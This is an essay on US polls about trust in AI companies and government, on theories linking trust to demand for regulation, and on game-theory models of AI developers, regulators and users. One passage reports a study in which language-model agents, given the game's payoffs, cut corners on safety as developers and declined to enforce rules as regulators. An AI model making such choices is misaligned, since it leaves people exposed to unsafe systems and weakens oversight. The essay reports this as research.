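# Public trust in AI companies and in government, and what it means for AI oversight

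## What surveys mean by trust, and what oversight requires

AI oversight means checking that companies develop and use artificial intelligence safely, through laws, mandatory tests, inspections and outside audits. Most Americans doubt both the companies and the government that would have to make oversight work. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yet large majorities in other polls favour regulation. Most respondents to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and most respondents to a Gallup poll said AI safety should be subject to rules.

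So a substantial share of the public wants more regulation from a government it expects to regulate badly. How surprising this is depends on what respondents had in mind, and pollsters use the word "trust" to ask about several different things.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives what has become a standard definition of trust. Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. The last clause separates trust from cooperation that relies on control. In the paper's example, an employee works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any foul play. The manager's control removes most of the risk, so the employee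 can cooperate without trusting his colleague. Similarly, a person who distrusts AI companies has a plain reason to want inspectors, but then depends on whoever employs the inspectors.

Polls measure something weaker than this, because respondents state an expectation about AI companies without putting anything at risk. Mayer and his co-authors borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom confidence means not considering the alternatives, while trust means choosing one course over others knowing that it may end in disappointment. The public has few alternatives here, since people cannot choose another regulator and can only partly avoid AI. In survey research on AI, then, trust in AI companies means a respondent's stated confidence that the firms will act responsibly or put safety first, and trust in government to regulate AI means stated confidence that a government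 can or will regulate it well. Neither measure shows what respondents would do if they had something at stake.

Whether the institution deserves the confidence is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the party one might trust. A company can test its models with great care and still have a terrible reputation, or the reverse, so opinion polls can't settle which companies are trustworthy. If companies are cutting corners, the public is right to distrust them, and an advertising campaign that raised trust without changing the companies' conduct would leave people worse off.

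Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of grounds for trustworthiness from earlier research to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a field, so a voter may think the government is good at paying pensions but hopeless at software. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, so most people would not credit a firm with integrity for consistently pursuing profit at any cost. Someone may rate an institution well on one ground and badly on another, thinking an AI company's engineers brilliant but its owners greedy, or a legislator honest but short of technical knowledge. More technical staff might ease doubts about the legislator's ability, but would not address doubts about the owners' motives.

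The model needs some adapting to fit public opinion. It was designed for two specific parties inside an organisation, such as an employee and a manager, and its idea of benevolence includes a personal attachment that a government can hardly have to each of its citizens. The distinction between competence and motive still applies reasonably well, and some questionnaires include it directly. The questionnaire in *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* has separate items on whether the federal government "has sufficient expertise to lead the country" and whether it "acts in the best interest of citizens".

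Pew's two questions measure different grounds for trust. The one on government concerns regulating "effectively", which is mostly a matter of competence, while the one on companies concerns developing and using AI "responsibly", which leans towards motive and principle. The gap between 67% and 59% therefore doesn't rank the two institutions on a single scale. A respondent could believe that companies would regulate themselves very effectively if they cared to, but that they don't care to.

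Scholars also use the word "trust" loosely. *The dimensionality of trust-relevant constructs in four institutional domains* describes a field in which researchers share no common definition of trust and measure it in many different ways. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. They found the word "trust" more than 100 times in the average paper, though only about a tenth of the papers had trust as their specific subject. They also warn that researchers often use "trust", "attitude" and "acceptance" interchangeably. A headline about trust in AI may refer to trust in a chatbot's accuracy, in the company that made it, or in the government.

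### What the questions ask

"Trust in government" covers at least three different questions. The oldest is a general one that US pollsters have asked since 1958, about how often people trust "the government in Washington to do what is right". *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) tracks the answers. Since the 1970s, trust has been consistently higher among supporters of the president's party. Millions of people revise their answer within months when the presidency changes hands, even though most of the civil servants who would write rules for AI stay in their jobs. The question therefore does not measure a considered view of regulatory skill.

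Surveys also ask about governments' power. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey that asked whether "governments have the power to regulate the development of AI", and whether they have the power "to effectively enforce regulations" on it. Someone who opposes regulation, or who expects governments to leave the power unused, could answer yes to both without trusting governments. The survey also asked directly how far people trusted governments. Bullock and his co-authors averaged all three answers into one index of government trust, but they acknowledged the objection that the two questions about power measure something else, and repeated their analysis with the direct question alone.

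Pew's wording comes closest to what matters for oversight because it specifies both the task and the standard. Pew asks about confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". But the answers don't show whether respondents who lack confidence expect weak rules, clumsy rules or none. They also don't show which part of the government respondents have in mind, and people may feel quite differently about Congress, the president and a technical agency.

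The answer options matter as much as the wording of the question. Pew asks respondents to rate each institution separately, as "a great deal", "quite a bit", "some", "not too much" or "none", so they can rate the government and the companies equally low. The 67% and the 59% each combine the bottom two answers and exclude "some". An analyst could make the headline gloomier by counting "some" as a lack of real confidence, or brighter by counting it as trust.

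A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between institutions. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) included a question about judging whether an AI model was safe, which began "If you had to pick, who do you trust more". Respondents could choose the US government or Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, or decline because they didn't know enough about the case. This kind of question measures which institution people trust more, but not how much they trust either one. Someone who would rate the government two out of ten and the company one would count as distrusting both on an absolute question, but as choosing the government on a forced choice. A poll in which most people distrust the government and a poll in which most prefer it to the companies can therefore both be right, even about the same people.

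Verasight also asked who should have "the final say" when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. This question is more about authority than trust, since a person may think elected governments should decide such things even if they decide them poorly. The options were also slightly uneven, because only the one favouring companies included a reason ("since they understand the technology better than regulators").

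Questions about support for regulation vary in the same way. Annenberg asks respondents to judge what the government has done so far, and "about the right amount" is one of the answers. Verasight asks about particular measures, such as outside review of powerful models before release, and offers four answers from strong support to strong opposition. It has no neutral option, so people with no real opinion have to pick a side. Percentages from the two designs should not be ranked together.

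### Samples, margins and coefficients

Most evidence on trust and AI comes from samples of one thousand to a few thousand people. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so each person's chance of selection is known. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often through websites that pay for completed surveys, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to take part. Pew and Annenberg use probability panels. Bullock and his co-authors used commercial online panels and recruited people to match the census on age, education, race, gender, income and region. Verasight combines random recruitment by post and text message with targeted recruitment online.

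Matching a sample to the census helps only with traits the census records. The census doesn't record how comfortable people are with technology, and people who sign up for online surveys may well be more comfortable with it than their neighbours, which would be a problem for surveys about AI. Probability samples also have a weakness, because most of the people pollsters select don't take part. Pew Research Center's cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage, is 3%. Pew corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one, so that the sample resembles the country on traits such as education, party and frequency of internet use.

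The margin of error expresses how far a result may be off simply because of who happened to fall into the sample. For all 5,119 of Pew's respondents it is 1.6 percentage points either way, so the 67% stands for something between about 65% and 69%. The convention is 95% confidence: if Pew repeated the survey many times, about 95 in every 100 such ranges would contain the true figure. The usual formula is

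margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(design effect)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of respondents, and the design effect is the price in precision that a pollster pays for weighting. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters normally quote that worst case. Annenberg's summer survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. The formula gives 2.7 points before the adjustment for weighting and 3.5 after it, in line with the margin that Annenberg reports.

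Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Pew's is 4.3 points for adults under 30 and 5.6 for Asian Americans. Comparisons between groups are less certain than either figure alone. Pew's margins for Republicans and Democrats are 2.3 and 2.2 points, but a gap between the parties has to exceed about 3.2 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Margins of error don't account for slanted questions or for samples that miss certain kinds of people. Verasight calculated its margin of 2.8 points with the formula for random samples, but it recruited some of its respondents through online targeting, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

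A correlation measures how closely two answers are related, from −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). Annenberg asked the same people some of the same questions about four months apart. Their two answers on how often they used AI had a correlation of 0.66, so heavy users mostly stayed heavy users, but many people changed their answers. Squaring the correlation shows that about 44% of the variation in one answer is associated with variation in the other.

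Correlations between survey answers are misleading when a third factor influences both answers. Some people are more disposed to trust than others, a trait that Mayer and his co-authors call propensity to trust, and such people tend to report high trust in both the government and the companies. If trust in government increases support for regulation and trust in companies reduces it, the two effects may partly cancel in the raw correlations. Researchers usually separate them with regression, fitting an equation that predicts support for regulation from several factors at once. Each factor's coefficient is the expected difference in support between two people who differ by one unit on that factor and are alike on every other factor in the equation.

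The measured link between a trait and an opinion depends on what else is held constant, as the results for age in the study by Bullock and colleagues show. The study measured differences in standard deviations, the usual gauge of how widely people spread around the average. With gender, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI held constant, respondents one standard deviation older were 0.10 standard deviations more in favour of slowing AI development. When the researchers also held constant trust in government, in companies and in AI technology, the figure fell to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. When they added perceived risk, or how much harm a respondent expects from AI, it rose to 0.09, although the respondents and their answers hadn't changed. A coefficient for trust is likewise hard to interpret without knowing what else was held constant. It also doesn't establish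 a cause, because people who want AI stopped may come to distrust the companies for that reason.

### What it takes for oversight to work

Support for regulation is most directly relevant to political feasibility, which is whether a government can adopt an oversight measure and keep it in force. A law requiring safety tests is politically feasible if legislators pass it over the industry's objections and the next government keeps it. Even for this, a poll alone is weak evidence, because a respondent can favour a measure without giving anything up for it and then not consider it when voting.

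Administrative feasibility is whether the overseer has the legal power, information, expertise and independence to do its job. An agency with full legal power to inspect a new AI model falls short if it has no staff who can interpret the test results. Statutes, budgets and staff lists are better evidence of feasibility than the survey items on whether governments "have the power" to regulate AI, because those items record the public's guesses, which may be poor.

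The remaining condition is legitimacy, which means that the public and the regulated firms accept an overseer's decisions as rightfully made. A company treats a regulator as legitimate if it delays a product on the regulator's order, even though it thinks the order is mistaken, because the regulator was entitled to give it. Trust is most clearly useful here. Bullock and his co-authors cite earlier research suggesting that people follow rules more readily when they trust the regulator. But rules on advanced AI would fall mainly on a few companies, and a poll of the general public is little help in predicting whether those companies would comply. The public's part is mostly to put up with the drawbacks of a decision, such as when a regulator holds back a product that people were looking forward to.

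## Theories of how trust affects regulation

It may be consistent to want more AI regulation while expecting the government to regulate badly. Before AI became a political issue, economists found that people in some countries thought officials were corrupt but still wanted them to control more of the economy. One explanation is that people who distrust business want it regulated, even by a poor regulator. Political scientists studying American attitudes to public spending concluded nearly the opposite, that people support government action when they trust the government. Some research on risk perception casts doubt on both views, because people's feelings about a technology may shape their trust in its regulators.

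These theories concern what the public wants, not whether a regulator does its job once it has public support. Researchers centred on Teesside University in England have used game theory since 2024 to study that second question for AI.

### Distrust as a source of demand

In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) try to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government. In their model, people first become either civic or uncivic, mostly through their upbringing, and then either do routine work or start a business. Routine work adds nothing to output and harms nobody. A business produces between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Civic entrepreneurs harm nobody, but each uncivic entrepreneur does an amount of harm e to society through pollution, dangerous products or cheating. Aghion and colleagues assume that e is greater than 1, so an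 uncivic business always does more harm than the value of what it produces.

Before any business opens, people vote on whether to regulate entry by requiring an official's permission. The officials come from the same population, so they are as likely to be honest as anyone else, and they cannot tell a civic applicant from an uncivic one. An honest official refuses everybody, fearing the harm uncivic businesses would do. A dishonest official sells permission. Civic entrepreneurs won't pay, while uncivic ones pay if the business will earn them more than the bribe. If the official asks for a bribe of b, a share 1 − b of uncivic applicants will pay, so the official's expected income is proportional to b(1 − b), which is highest at b = 1/2.

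Call the civic share of the population α. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives civic entrepreneurs to break ties, society's net output is

without regulation: A = 1/2 − (1 − α)e

with regulation: R = ½(1 − α)² × (3/4 − e)

The term (1 − α)² appears because a business now opens only when an uncivic entrepreneur meets an uncivic official. Only the more productive half of those entrepreneurs can afford the bribe, so the businesses that open produce 3/4 on average.

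Suppose that e is 1.5 and that everyone is uncivic. Without regulation, net output is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Regulation by thoroughly corrupt officials raises it to −0.375. The officials only want money, but the bribe they charge keeps out half of the harmful businesses. If 90% of people are civic, regulation lowers net output from 0.35 to slightly below zero, because the officials block nearly all the good businesses along with the bad ones. Voters switch from wanting regulation to opposing it when the civic share passes about 63%.

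The model also explains why people who already have corrupt regulation may want more of it. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." In the wholly uncivic society, everyone knows that officials take bribes but still wants them to approve fewer businesses, because a complete ban on new ones would raise net output from −0.375 to zero.

Upbringing then keeps each society as it is. Without regulation, a civic person does slightly better than an uncivic one because of the small bonus. With regulation, an uncivic person expects to earn an extra 3(1 − α)/8, partly from running a business that a civic person could not open and partly from taking bribes. Where everyone is uncivic, that extra income is 0.375, and two-thirds of it comes from bribes. So the model has two stable outcomes, or equilibria. In one, everybody is civic and nobody wants regulation. In the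 other, everybody is uncivic, regulation is heavy, and children learn that uncivic people earn more.

The bribery part of the model applies least well to AI. Bribes do some good in the model only because half of the harmful businesses can't afford them, whereas the biggest AI companies could afford almost any bribe. The model also assumes that every uncivic business does the same amount of harm, but the richest AI developers build the most capable systems and could probably do the most damage. A corrupt AI regulator might therefore stop a few small developers but not the richest ones. The more general argument, that people will want regulation even from a bad regulator if they believe it would prevent more harm than it caused, doesn't depend on bribery.

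Another simplification is that officials and entrepreneurs are equally honest, whereas polls measure trust in governments and companies separately. Varying the honesty of each group separately in the same model, with e still at 1.5, gives the following net output.

| Uncivic share of entrepreneurs | No regulation | Corrupt officials | Honest officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.38 | 0 |
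| 40% | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0 |

People who think all companies are dishonest should want regulation, and people who think nearly all are honest should oppose it, whatever they think of government officials. Their opinion of officials should affect their choice only if they think some companies are honest and many are not. On this reading, the people who distrust both AI companies and the government but still want regulation are those who think very badly of the companies.

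In the paper, Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries. They measured distrust as the share of World Values Survey respondents who said that you need to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation of entry as the number of steps an entrepreneur must complete to open a business legally. Differences in distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in regulation of entry (R² = 0.32). The Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tended to have low trust and many steps. Distrust accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the rigidity of employment law (R² = 0.11).

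The relationship disappeared among poor countries. Some of the main exceptions were former communist countries, which combined high distrust with light regulation. The paper's explanation is that they had not yet settled into either equilibrium. This is plausible for countries ten years out of communism, but the model is harder to test if exceptions can be set aside this way. Given these exceptions and the results for poor countries, the pattern may not hold everywhere people now use AI.

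Survey evidence on what individuals want bears more directly on the question about AI than the number of business permits does. Comparing people within the same country, Aghion and colleagues found that those with no confidence in major companies leaned 0.20 points further, on a ten-point scale, towards saying that the government should take more responsibility. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03 points, too small to distinguish from zero. As the theory requires, distrust of companies went with a stronger demand for government, and distrust of officials did not weaken that demand. However, the effect is small, and the survey question was about who should provide for people, which is closer to welfare than to regulation.

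More surprisingly, a 2006 survey of 28 post-communist countries found that people who distrusted their government were about 3 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may be preferable to a market one, and people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely. The model is consistent with this, but so is the simpler explanation that people who had preferred central planning all along had good reason to distrust a government that was dismantling it.

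Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence on demand for regulation as consistent with distrust causing regulation, "if not proving" it. To study whether regulation in turn affects distrust, they looked at the end of communism, which they interpret as a sudden loosening of state control in societies with little trust. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more in these countries than in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Distrust of companies and of other people did not clearly rise more than in the OECD. Much else was happening in eastern Europe at the time, so this is weak support for a general law. Still, the model gives no reason to expect that people who demand AI regulation out of distrust will become more trusting once they have it.

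### Trust as a shortcut

Few people can judge the details of a spending bill, and fewer still could judge those of a law on testing AI models. One theory in political science holds that people use their trust in government as a shortcut. Those who think the government generally does things well tend to support its doing more, while those who think it incompetent or dishonest tend to oppose this. Hetherington used this theory in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) to explain why Americans had become less supportive of liberal social programmes. He argued that they had lost trust in the government, not that they had become more conservative.

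People need trust mainly when supporting a policy means giving something up. *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending* (Rudolph and Evans, 2005) found that trust made much more difference to support for spending among conservatives than among liberals. Conservatives need some reassurance to set aside a general dislike of public spending, whereas liberals who want the programme anyway don't need much faith in the people running it. *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Tax Cuts* (Rudolph, 2009) found the reverse pattern for tax cuts, with trust in government increasing support only among liberals.

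If trust can increase support for both spending and tax cuts, it makes people more willing to go along with whatever the government proposes. A trusting citizen might therefore support strict testing of AI models under one president and the repeal of those tests under the next. On this theory, trust increases support for AI regulation only if people see regulation as something the government wants. Devine (2026) said in a talk that the basic argument, in which more trust means more support for government involvement, leads to "conflicting and contradictory expectations".

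For trust to affect opinions on a policy, the subject also has to be on people's minds. *Political Trust and Redistribution Preferences* (Devine, 2024) describes earlier American research which found that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, trust in government stopped predicting opinions on redistribution and began to predict opinions on foreign and defence policy. Presumably people were now judging the government on its handling of security. Most people probably don't think about AI when they say whether they trust the government. If so, their trust in government to regulate AI should predict their views on AI policy better than their general trust does.

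Most of the research behind the theory compares trusting people with distrustful people at a single point in time. Devine tested whether changing people's trust changes the policies they want, in four experiments with nearly 7,000 people in the United Kingdom between 2020 and 2022. Some participants read an anonymous scientist's flattering description of working with the government, some read an unflattering one, and others read about working in a bookshop. The descriptions of the government barely changed how much redistribution participants wanted, even when the question mentioned higher taxes, which is when trust should matter most.

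Devine also followed about 12,600 people in Switzerland over 19 years. More trusting people consistently favoured redistribution more, but when a person's trust rose or fell, their support for redistribution did not rise or fall with it. Some lasting characteristic may make certain people both more trusting and more supportive of redistribution. Of two earlier American experiments that Devine reviews, one found no effect and the other found a small effect on support for transfers to the poor.

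The theory describes a real correlation, but there is little evidence of a causal effect, at least for redistribution. AI could be different because many people have no settled view on regulating it and may rely more on trust as a shortcut, whereas most have made up their minds about taxes and welfare after generations of debate. This is a guess, and the redistribution results are a good reason not to assume it is right.

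### Trust as a consequence of attitudes

Both theories so far treat trust as a cause. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, questioned this for genetically modified (GM) food, using three sets of survey data from the British public. They compared two explanations of why people who trust the regulators of GM food also tend to find the food acceptable. In the causal chain account, trust in regulators causes acceptance, because someone who thinks the regulators are careful concludes that the food on sale must be safe enough. In the associationist view, people start with a general opinion of GM food, and their answers about the risks, the benefits and the regulators follow from it.

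The results favoured the associationist view. Trust in regulation appeared to reflect how acceptable people found GM food, and a general good or bad feeling, which psychologists call affect, accounted for much of the overlap between their answers. The same could happen with AI. A translator who is losing work to chatbots may tell a pollster that the government can't regulate AI, and a student who loves them may say that it is doing fine, even though neither could name an official responsible for it. A question about trust would then largely measure whether people like AI. Improving an agency's reputation would do little to change what people think of AI, while a frightening accident might turn them against AI, its makers and its regulators at once.

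Poortinga and Pidgeon studied whether people accept GM food, not whether they want stricter rules for it. Applying the idea to support for regulation assumes that people who dislike a technology want more restrictions on it, which seems safe enough in most cases. A bigger weakness is that survey answers can fit one explanation better than another without showing what came first in a person's mind. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the literature in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that most studies in this field are surveys, which reveal little about causes. The review also found that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked, so the result for GM food may not hold for AI.

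### When enforcement pays

Public demand may be enough to create a regulator, but the regulator can still neglect its work. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a game between users, AI developers and regulators. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which members of each group copy peers who are doing better instead of calculating their best move, so successful strategies spread.

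Each user chooses whether to adopt an AI product, each developer chooses whether to follow the safety rules, and each regulator chooses whether to enforce them. The table shows the payoffs when the user adopts the product.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Safe | Does not enforce | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
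| Unsafe | Enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | εb_U | b_P | b_R |

Here b_U is the user's benefit from safe AI, and ε is the fraction of it that remains if the AI is unsafe. A negative ε means unsafe AI does the user more harm than good. The developer earns b_P from a sale, pays c_P for safety work, and loses u if a regulator punishes it. The regulator receives funding of b_R, spends c_R on enforcement, and spends another v on punishing an unsafe developer. If the user doesn't use the AI, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer still pays c_P and an enforcing regulator still spends c_R.

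In this game, "trust" means adopting the product. Adoption carries a risk that answering a poll does not, but it does not separate trust in the developer from trust in the regulator.

Let x be the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who are safe. To see whether enforcement pays, subtract what a regulator gets by not enforcing from what it gets by enforcing. The funding b_R arrives either way and cancels out. The regulator always spends c_R on enforcement, and it spends v whenever it comes across an unsafe developer with a customer, which happens with probability x(1 − y). The gain from enforcing is therefore

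−c_R − x(1 − y)v

Both costs are positive, so the gain is always negative. The expression doesn't include the fine u, so tougher penalties for developers don't help, because a regulator that isn't enforcing the rules never imposes a penalty.

Being safe changes a developer's payoff by −c_P + uxz, where z is the share of regulators who enforce. Once regulators stop enforcing, z is zero and being safe only lowers the payoff, so developers cut corners too. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it does them more good than harm. Otherwise, society ends up with unsafe AI that nobody uses.

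Governments might try to fix this by paying regulators a reward, b_fo, for each unsafe developer they catch. The gain from enforcing becomes −c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v), which can be positive. For one set of values in the paper, c_R is 0.5 and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, so if everyone adopts, enforcing is worthwhile as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. But regulators earn fewer rewards as developers become safer, so they enforce less. Developers then become less safe, and enforcing becomes worthwhile again. Alalawi and colleagues found these cycles in some of their simulations.

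Their other solution relies on users who are more discerning. Suppose that regulators' records are public and that users adopt AI only under a regulator with a good one. A regulator that neglects its work now loses its funding, because its users leave. The gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

If all developers comply, y is 1 and the last term is zero. The regulator then benefits from enforcing when x > c_R/b_R, that is, when the share of discerning users exceeds the cost of enforcement divided by the funding. A regulator with funding of 4 and enforcement costs of 0.5 has reason to keep enforcing if more than 12.5% of users are discerning. If enforcement costs 5, the required share is 125%, so the regulator has no reason to enforce even if every user is discerning. Unlike the reward for catching offenders, this incentive remains when every developer complies.

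Developers need a larger share of discerning users to comply than regulators need to enforce. With a fine of 1.5 and safety costs of 0.5, developers do better by complying only if xz is above one third. If a fifth of users were discerning, regulators would have reason to enforce, but developers would still do better by not complying, because too few potential customers would be buying.

High enforcement costs are a realistic assumption for advanced AI. Alalawi and colleagues point out that evaluating the most capable models requires expensive computing hardware and scarce experts, whom AI companies also want to hire. They recommend building government expertise and subsidising promising evaluators, both of which would lower the cost of enforcement in their model. In their simulations with costly enforcement, discerning users alone did not make AI safe, and they reduced the use of unsafe AI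 where it was still worth having.

The condition x > c_R/b_R depends on trust that responds to the regulator's record, because only people who change their behaviour in light of that record give the regulator a reason to do better. In this version of the game, everyone who isn't discerning stays away from AI. Adding users who adopt AI regardless of what the regulator does would not strengthen its incentive, since they bring in the same funding whether or not it enforces. People who distrust every regulator would not strengthen it either. Much of the general trust in government that American polls measure doesn't seem to respond to the government's record, since it follows the president's party.

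### Where the regulator's money comes from

The whole solution with discerning users depends on the assumption that a regulator gets funding only when people adopt AI. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, suggest this could happen if taxes on sales of AI products paid for regulation, or if governments spent more on it as more people used AI.

If the regulator instead receives a fixed annual budget, its funding stays the same even though users can still avoid AI when it has a bad record. The term b_R x drops out, and the gain from enforcing becomes −c_R + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y). This is negative again without a reward for catching offenders, however discerning the users are, and it is negative even with a reward when all developers comply. The encouraging result therefore doesn't apply to an agency on a fixed budget.

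A legislature could make up for the missing link by cutting the budget of an agency with a bad record or dismissing its head. If a neglectful agency were sure to lose an amount L, enforcing the rules would be worthwhile for it whenever L was greater than c_R plus any cost of punishing offenders. The people who mattered would then be voters and legislators who follow the agency's record, including those who never use AI.

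Funding from adoption also gives the regulator a financial interest in the spread of the products it is supposed to check, a drawback that the game leaves out. In the model, a regulator can get a good reputation only by enforcing, but a real one might find it cheaper to publish reassuring reports, particularly if hardly anyone outside the industry could tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Alalawi and colleagues had private audit firms partly in mind when they described regulators as self-interested, and a firm whose income depends on how much AI people use would be strongly tempted to do this.

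Buscemi and colleagues described the payoffs of the same game to copies of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and had them choose as user, developer and regulator. In single-round games, making users' trust conditional on the regulator's reputation led the GPT-4o agents to trust and comply more, even when enforcement was expensive. The Mistral agents did the reverse, with users refusing to adopt AI, developers cutting corners and regulators not enforcing, even when enforcement was cheap. Over ten rounds, compliance among GPT-4o developers and regulators started high and declined, while the Mistral agents mostly trusted and complied throughout.

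Since the payoffs were identical and only the language model changed, these results are better evidence about the two models than about regulation. They are still a warning to governments that might ask AI systems for advice on regulatory design, because the answer could depend on which system they use.

### When users stop checking

People come to rely on a product over time, which a model that treats trust as a single decision to adopt misses. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and can check whether the product is safe, though checking slightly lowers their payoff. In this model, trusting means checking less often. Some users always adopt and never check, and some never adopt. Others check every round and leave if they find a problem. More trusting users check every round until they have seen, say, three safe rounds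 in a row, and after that check only a quarter of the time. The model represents regulation as a fixed penalty for unsafe developers.

In one of the paper's examples, a developer earns 4 in each round when users adopt, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1. If users never check, a safe developer makes 3.5 a round and an unsafe one makes 3.9. If users check, an unsafe developer sells only in the first of ten rounds before losing the customer, for an average of 0.39 a round. The loss of future sales is a far stronger deterrent than the penalty. If everyone adopts at first, developers have reason to stay safe as long as more than about 11% of users check.

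Each user would rather leave the checking to somebody else. When all products are safe, a user who never checks gets the same benefit as one who does, without the effort, so users gradually stop checking and developers can exploit this. Bashir and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on how much effort checking took. When it took little, developers became and remained safe. When it took a moderate amount, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. When it took a lot, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and eventually almost nobody used the product. Over the long run, the model settles into safe AI that people use widely, unsafe AI that people use widely, or unsafe AI that people avoid.

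Full trust is dangerous for users in this model because it lets companies shift more and more risk onto them. AI is both safe and widely used only if penalties exceed the cost of safety and checking is easy enough that some users keep doing it. Bashir and colleagues recommend accessible audits, standard documentation and independent evaluations, which would make checking easier.

The model may still make checking look more effective than it is. Its developers are either always safe or always unsafe, but an obvious strategy for a real company would be to behave well until users check less, then cut corners. An ordinary user can notice that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but can't find out whether the underlying AI model would help somebody build a weapon. In all of these games, the harm from unsafe AI also falls on the person using it. If it falls on other people, as in the model of Aghion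 and colleagues, users may have little reason to check or to leave, and protection has to come through politics.

### What the theories predict for surveys

Trust in government to regulate AI is the best measure for telling the theories apart, because each predicts a different relationship between that trust and support for regulation. If trust works as a shortcut, people with more of it should support regulation more, at least while the government appears to favour regulation. The link should be strongest among people for whom regulation is a sacrifice, such as those who generally dislike government interference or who use AI heavily and would have to wait longer for new products. If attitudes to AI determine both trust and support for regulation, the raw correlation should be negative, since people who fear AI will both think poorly of its regulators and want tighter rules.

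According to the theory that distrust creates demand for regulation, people's views of companies matter more than their views of government. People who think AI companies are dishonest would want regulation almost regardless of what they think of the government. Among people who are unsure about the companies, those who think better of the government would want more regulation. A survey that reports one average for all respondents would not show this difference.

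The predicted effects can also cancel out. A near-zero correlation between trust in government and support for regulation might mean that trust is irrelevant, or that the shortcut raises the correlation while fear of AI lowers it. Holding perceived risk constant should help distinguish these explanations.

The demand theory and the theory that attitudes to AI come first both predict that people with low trust in AI companies will be more supportive of regulation, so that correlation can't show which theory is right. An experiment that changes people's trust would be more informative. Convincing people that AI companies are dishonest should increase support for regulation if distrust creates the demand for it, but should have little effect if attitudes to AI come first. Researchers would have to choose the example of dishonesty carefully. A story about a company hiding a dangerous flaw makes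 AI itself seem more dangerous, so a rise in support would fit either theory. A story about a company cheating on its taxes would be a better test, because it gives people a reason to distrust the company without making AI seem more dangerous.

A change of president offers a rougher test of the shortcut theory. Supporters of the winning party should become more favourable to whatever AI policy the new administration adopts, including deregulation, as their trust in government rises. But partisanship alone would produce much the same shift, so it would be only weak evidence for the theory.

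In the game models, the level of trust measured by a single poll matters very little. Someone who would answer "none" whatever the regulator did gives it no more reason to enforce the rules than someone who would always answer "a great deal". To find out how many people are discerning, meaning that their trust depends on what the regulator does, a pollster would have to question the same respondents before and after a regulator punished a company or conspicuously failed to.

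## US polls on companies and government

Whether Americans trust AI companies more than their government depends on how pollsters ask. The companies usually come out slightly ahead when people rate the two separately, but people favor the government by a wide margin when they have to choose which should settle questions of AI safety. It also matters who is president. The party more confident that the government can regulate AI effectively changed between 2024 and 2026, although most Democrats and most Republicans doubted it in both years.

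### Rating each institution separately

Pew asked its two questions of February 2026 in random order, so neither institution always came first. It found that 33% of adults had at least some confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 25% had at least some confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2% had a great deal of confidence in the companies and 1% in the government, while 6% were unsure about the companies and 7% about the government.

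Since 67% of adults distrust the government and 59% distrust the companies, between 26% (67 + 59 − 100) and 59% must distrust both. The share is probably towards the upper end, because people who distrust one institution tend to distrust others, but these totals don't establish the common claim that most Americans trust neither.

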